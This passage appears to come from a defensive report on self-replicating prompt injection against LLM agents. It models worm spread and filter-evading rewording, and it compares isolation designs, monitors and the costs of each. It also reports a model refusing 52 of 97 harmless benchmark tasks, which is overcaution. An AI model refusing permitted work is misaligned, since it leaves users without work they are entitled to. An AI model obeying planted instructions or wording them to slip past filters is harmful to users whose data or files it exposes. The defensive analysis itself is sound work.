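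The table starts with 99 agents that have the old wording and one that has the new. A generation is one round of passing the text on.

| Generation | Old wording | New wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 57.7 | 58.3 |

After five generations, the outbreak would be 85% smaller, but half of the remaining copies would have the wording that gets past the filter. Someone who watched only the total might conclude that the filter was working.

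Isolation works differently. Suppose a share f of agents are isolated, and they neither obey the text nor carry it. If contacts are random, the reproduction number is

3 × (1 − f)

The average number of agents that each infected agent goes on to infect is below 1 only if more than two thirds of agents are isolated. Rewording the prompt doesn't help it infect isolated agents, but it can still infect the rest. If those remaining agents use the filter, isolating slightly more than one third of agents is enough, even against the variant that passes the filter half the time.

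Carriers raise the requirement. Suppose each isolated agent that receives the text passes it, as data, to m other agents on average. With random contacts, the reproduction number becomes

3 × (1 − f) + m × f

| Share isolated | No carrying | m = 0.5 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

With m = 0.5, more than 80% of agents must be isolated to bring the number below 1. With m = 1, no amount of isolation does so, although the text does less harm as fewer agents obey it. An assistant that forwards each day's calendar to one colleague could come close to m = 1 if the colleague also uses an agent and the text arrives intact.

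Agents probably don't contact each other at random. Some companies may isolate all their agents while others isolate none, and agents probably deal most often with others in the same company. Suppose 70% of agents are isolated and don't carry the prompt. With random contacts the reproduction number is 0.9, but if half of an unprotected agent's contacts are also unprotected, the number among unprotected agents is 1.5. The prompt can then keep spreading in that group even though the average for the whole population is below 1. She, Paré and Hale (2023), in *Distributed Reproduction Numbers of Networked Epidemics*, propose separate reproduction numbers for the parts of a network because a single number can't describe individual communities.

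Clustering can also help the defender. If developers isolate the agents that unprotected agents contact most, so that only a fifth of an unprotected agent's contacts are unprotected, the number falls to 0.6.

How long an agent stays infected also matters. In the model by Gu and colleagues, an infected agent that starts a conversation infects its partner with probability β, and each infected agent recovers with probability γ per round. An agent starts half of its conversations, so it infects β/2 others per round at first, for an average of 1/γ rounds. The reproduction number is therefore β/(2γ), and the infection dies out if β is no more than twice γ. A developer could meet this condition by clearing agents' memories more often or by blocking more copies. Gu and colleagues left open how to design a practical defence.

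Zhang and colleagues estimate reproduction numbers from 2.0 to 4.2 for OpenClaw agents by multiplying their measured success rates by an assumed five contacts per cycle. With random contacts and no carriers, isolating 50% to 76% of agents would reduce these numbers to 1. But the estimates cover only one cycle, and the planted text stayed in the agent's files through five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. If people clear 5% of infected agents per cycle, an outbreak shrinks only when each infected agent causes fewer than 0.05 new infections per cycle. Even for the lowest estimate, 2.0, this would require isolating more than 97% of agents.

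Real agents may be harder to infect than these estimates suggest. The number of contacts is an assumption, and an infected agent in the tests could make three attempts on each target, with up to eight messages per attempt.

### Selection among the unprotected agents

If isolated agents never pass the prompt on and contacts are random, isolation reduces every variant's reproduction number by the same proportion, so it gives no wording an advantage over another. Some wordings still spread better than others among unprotected agents, and if isolation has brought the reproduction number only slightly below 1, a better wording can raise it above 1 again. With 70% of agents isolated, a reproduction number of 3 falls to 0.9, but a variant that would reach 4 without any defence still has 1.2.

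Keeping the reproduction number, R, well below 1 also gives the text fewer opportunities to change. One planted copy reaches an average of 1 / (1 − R) agents, including the first, which is 10 agents when R is 0.9 and 2.5 when R is 0.6. The attacker can plant more copies, but then has to do some of the work that replication was supposed to save.

Isolated agents that pass text along also exert selection pressure on it. If they paste it unchanged, the wording doesn't matter, but an attacker gains by putting the text where plans routinely forward it, such as in a meeting description. If a quarantined model rewrites the text, the copies that survive will be those that look worth including or whose wording gets the model to include them.

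None of these studies reports a self-replicating prompt that evolved, or even spread, outside an experiment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Morris II showed such a worm was feasible, but that no one had observed it on public email systems. The studies were laboratory tests and simulations rather than surveys of working agents, so they can't rule out such spread or evolution elsewhere. Even in the laboratory, the reported improvements to these prompts came from researchers or search programs. When Zhang and colleagues let agents rewrite the text as they passed it on, it became less effective.

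## What does isolation cost, and who uses it?

Isolated agents are slower, cost more to run and complete fewer tasks. Somebody also has to write the rules, and users may have to approve any action the rules don't cover. These drawbacks help explain why, in late 2026, the best-known agent products still seem to rely mainly on automated checks, sandboxes and approvals.

### Tasks that an isolated agent doesn't finish

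Some tasks are impossible for an isolated agent because the next step depends on text that its planner isn't allowed to read. Others are possible, but the planner gets them wrong because it has to plan without seeing any results.

Comparing strong and weak models gives some idea of how much each problem matters. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL in every agent of a multi-agent system on the 112 industrial tasks from AssetOpsBench. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

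| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 20.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 21.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 43.8 |

GPT-5.5 completed 82.1% of the tasks with CaMeL, so isolation made at most about 18% of them impossible. Flash-Lite lost 43.8 points, so at least 26 of those points came from mistakes on tasks that a better model could do under the same restrictions.

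A common difficulty is that the planner needs to be told the format of a tool's results. An ordinary agent can call the tool and inspect what it returns, but an isolated planner has to write code that handles the results before they exist. The benchmarks' tool descriptions didn't specify the format, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to every description before CaMeL performed reasonably well. They consider this modest work that a developer does once for each set of tools.

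Refusals can also make isolation appear to reduce task completion more than it does. On MultiAgentDojo, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. On the other 45, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4% with CaMeL, a loss of three tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues cite performance losses of up to 30% for single agents on AgentDojo in the original tests of CaMeL and FIDES. Detectors can reduce performance just as much. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed 60.9% of AgentDojo's user tasks under attack with no defence, but 32.0% with a detector. Some of the benchmark's attacks overwrite information that the task needs, such as the bill the user wants to pay, so the agent could not have completed those tasks under any defence.

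### Why narrow agents lose less

How much an agent loses depends heavily on its job, as two of the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate.

One is a customer-service chatbot for a furniture shop. It answers questions about prices and opening hours, and can file a return, book an installation or cancel an order. It draws on the shop's own records, so the main risk is the customer's message. For example, an attacker might persuade a customer to paste in a prompt that leaks the customer's data through a link.

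The shop could use a classifier to reject messages that aren't about furniture, but an attacker could put a furniture question and an unrelated request in the same message. The action selector is safer. It compares each message with a list of requests that the developers wrote, and runs one only if the message is similar enough to it. An attacker may be able to trigger the wrong request, but every request on the list should be safe to run. The chatbot will turn away customers with legitimate requests that the developers didn't foresee, though a furniture shop can probably foresee most of what its customers will ask.

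The other case is a software engineering agent that reads online documentation, installs packages, and writes and publishes code. Any page or package it reads could contain an injection. Asking the programmer to approve sensitive actions removes much of the benefit of automation, and it isn't very safe either. Instead of installing a malicious package, the agent could add a line of code that requires it, and the programmer might install the package themselves when the program fails to build.

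In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model reads the documentation and converts it into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to get through this conversion, but the agent also loses the explanations and example code, which are often what a programmer needs most.

The chatbot has few possible actions, all known in advance, while a coding agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do next. Computer-use agents have the same difficulty. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 41% of the branch conditions in these agents' plans depended on what the agent observed, compared with 14% in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo.

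An email and calendar assistant is closer to the chatbot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to limit it only slightly in most uses, because outsiders' messages shouldn't determine its actions anyway. The schedule assistant fits this description well.

### Time and money

CaMeL needs extra model calls to write its programs and read untrusted content. *ToolFence* (2026) timed CaMeL on 200 AgentDojo cases with the model Qwen3-max. The average case took 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds with no defence.

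This measurement comes from the developers of a competing defence, which took 10.3 seconds. ToolFence saves time by having ordinary software approve any call that matches a plan, while a model reviews the rest. If untrusted text can influence that review, only a recognition-based defence protects calls outside the plan.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) puts the price of a full AgentDojo run at $12.38 with CaMeL and $6.68 without a defence. With CaMeL, the models wrote about 25 times as much text, presumably because the planner has to write programs.

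*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) also found that isolation roughly doubled the cost of a task, for a browser agent whose planner considers one page element at a time. But the median increase was only about a quarter of a cent. Planning became much slower too, although running the model calls in parallel would cut the median planning time by about 85%.

A cheaper quarantined model can offset some of the cost. CaMeL's designers, whom Willison quotes, expect reading to be easier than planning, so a small model may be good enough. If that model runs on the user's computer, the planner's provider never sees the user's emails.

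### Writing the rules

Someone has to specify which data a monitor should trust and which calls it should allow. Willison worries about leaving this to users because he finds access policies hard to work out himself, even after two decades in application security.

Developers can do some of the work for them. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a gateway that adds labels and policies to existing tool servers. For each tool, somebody has to specify the structure of its output, write a function that labels its results, and write a policy or choose a built-in one. A quicker method uses the descriptions that some tools already carry, though it is only as reliable as those descriptions. For example, the monitor can always allow a tool that only reads from a closed set of data, and always ask a person about a destructive one.

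Even simple labels require judgement. GitHub's tool server marks text from public code repositories as untrusted and text from private ones as trusted. This rule is convenient, but a private repository may contain an outsider's text, such as a bug report that an employee pasted in.

In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) propose creating such specifications by extracting a profile of the agent's purpose and limits from company policies, the agent's role and its configuration. This could save work, but the profile will inherit any gaps in those sources.

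Good rules can also prevent mistakes when nobody is attacking. In one of Microsoft's examples, an assistant answers a user's email after reading a colleague's preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another colleague, Marco, has asked about sales but isn't allowed to see the figures yet. The labels prevent the assistant from sending him the figures without approval.

### Fewer interruptions, or more?

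Isolation can reduce the number of approvals an agent needs, compared with asking about every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that agents would need on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed 48.2 in total across the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed 18.8. FIDES completed 50.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

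They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the rules and tries to avoid breaking them. It completed 59.1% of tasks without approval. With another model, o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

Prudentia can reduce the number of approvals by asking the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But Prudentia then treats everything in the email as trusted. If an attacker has added an eleventh job, the user has approved that too, though they might have noticed it in a separate request.

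These figures are calculations that assume a person would approve every action in a successfully completed task. They also depend on the baseline, which is an agent that asks about everything. Anthropic has already replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check, and an isolated agent might well interrupt its user more often than Claude Code now does.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* describes GAAP, a system that asks the user before it discloses private data. GAAP saves the answers for reuse, which reduced the average from 3.8 requests per task to 1.5. Conseca, a rival system, averaged only 0.2 requests per task, but often because its model classified a disclosure as safe without asking the user.

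### What developers have deployed

A sponsored article from the security company Sophos, which SC Media published in August 2026, claims that no mainstream agent product has adopted CaMeL or the dual-model design. It names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI.

Microsoft's documentation shows that the claim doesn't extend to toolkits for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Microsoft's Agent Framework now included FIDES. Developers who turn it on get the dual-model design by default, but FIDES is optional and Microsoft still calls it experimental.

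GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, also has an experimental version of these controls, which users have to switch on. It keeps one label for everything the agent has read and checks some of the tools on GitHub's server. According to Microsoft, this limits what the agent can do after reading untrusted text, but the planner still reads that text.

The table summarises the documented defences of several products and toolkits. It leaves out model training, which most large developers also use.

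| Product | Main documented defence | Planner kept away from untrusted text? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Optional FIDES module | Yes, with FIDES on and its default settings |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Optional labels and checks on some tools | No |
| Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code | Approval for any call that does more than read | No sign of it |
| Claude Code | Automated check by default, optional sandbox | No, according to SC Media |
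| OpenClaw | Optional sandbox for tool calls | No sign of it |

Kolluri and colleagues add that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Computer Use ask for confirmation before consequential actions. SC Media's claim is harder to check for Cursor and Gemini CLI, because a company can use a design without describing it publicly.

A sandbox is a form of isolation that restricts which files and networks a program can reach. It protects the computer around the agent, but not the agent's choice of actions. As SC Media points out, an agent that needs both a password and internet access for its work can still leak the password from inside a sandbox.

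Slow adoption is understandable if customers want capable agents and haven't yet suffered serious attacks. SC Media reports that companies have abandoned trials of agents that were too restricted to be useful, and that most well-known attacks are still research demonstrations. But it also cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

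### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers who can't isolate the planner can still limit which abilities an agent combines. In 2025, Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, find private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents that kind of theft, however the attacker words the instruction.

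Microsoft applies this idea to a known attack on coding assistants. An attacker posts an issue (a public bug report or request) that asks for information from a private repository. The assistant is allowed to read both the issue and the private repository, but the monitor then prevents it from posting anything in public. If the assistant has read only public material, or only private material, it can carry on. The rule depends on what the assistant has read during a task, and the assistant can keep all its tools.

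Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, covers more than theft. It recommends that an agent be able to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things in the outside world.

An obvious objection is that two properties can be enough for an attack.

| What the agent has | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input and the ability to change things | Make it post a malicious link or damage a file |
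| Untrusted input and access to private data | Make it give its user a false summary |
| Private data and the ability to change things | Nothing, provided that all its input really is trustworthy |

In Microsoft's example of the first case, a planted issue makes an agent overwrite the settings that control how a project builds its software. This can do serious harm even if no private data leaves the system. The Rule of Two would forbid such an agent only if the developer regards the repository as a sensitive system. Microsoft uses a separate rule that blocks the agent from writing to files once it has read untrusted text.

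The Rule of Two still helps identify the most dangerous agents. The schedule assistant has all three properties, since it reads outsiders' invitations, has access to the user's calendar and sends email. It could not do its job without all three, so it needs more detailed controls.

### Denying calls by default

A default-deny monitor blocks every tool call that no rule permits. In Microsoft's example, an agent posts messages in a workplace chat channel, and the monitor allows a message that satisfies either of the two FIDES rules, trusted action or permitted flow. Otherwise, the monitor asks the user.

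These rules control who receives private data, but they don't check whether a message is misleading. They also depend on correct labels. If a developer forgets to label a tool in Microsoft's Agent Framework, the framework treats that tool's data as trusted and public, so one omission can let a planted instruction through a strict policy. Microsoft is considering making "untrusted" the default.

SC Media recommends a similar approach for passwords and access keys. The agent calls a tool by name, and a separate program supplies the password without showing it to the agent. If the agent can still choose the web address, an injection could make it send the password to an attacker's server. A stricter version fixes the address and lets the agent choose only the tool and its parameters, but SC Media found no single project that fully provides this.

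### Combining detection with isolation

Willison considers a detector that catches 99% of attacks useless on its own. A detector in front of an isolated agent doesn't need to be as accurate, because an attack it misses doesn't give the attacker control of the agent's actions.

Suppose attackers plant 1,000 texts (the figures are invented). A detector lets 10% through, and 30% of those would hijack an ordinary agent, so 30 attacks succeed. If the attackers learn to get past the detector 90% of the time, 270 succeed. If the agent behind the detector follows a fixed plan, none of these texts can add an action, even after the attackers adapt. But the number that reach the quarantined model still rises from 100 to 900, and some of those may corrupt a value or the body of a message.

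Used alongside isolation, the detector reduces the load on the isolated agent as long as attackers don't adapt to it. The developer can also raise its threshold to reduce false alarms. If the detector replaces isolation, the developer can't raise the threshold as far, and attackers have the same reason as before to search for wording that gets past it.

Recognition can also help after the monitor has allowed a call. Copty and colleagues point out that an action can stay within an agent's permissions and still be wrong for its job. They used their profiles to check more than 10,000 completed AgentDojo runs for signs that an attack had diverted the agent. Given a diverted run and a normal one, the check would rank the diverted run more suspicious 94.9% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a check without information about the agent. As with other detectors, this accuracy may not hold against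 attackers who adapt.

When a system combines a detector with isolation, the detector can safely add restrictions, for example by blocking a call that the monitor would have allowed. But if the system marks a text as trusted because the detector found nothing wrong with it, an attacker who gets past the detector also gets past the isolation.
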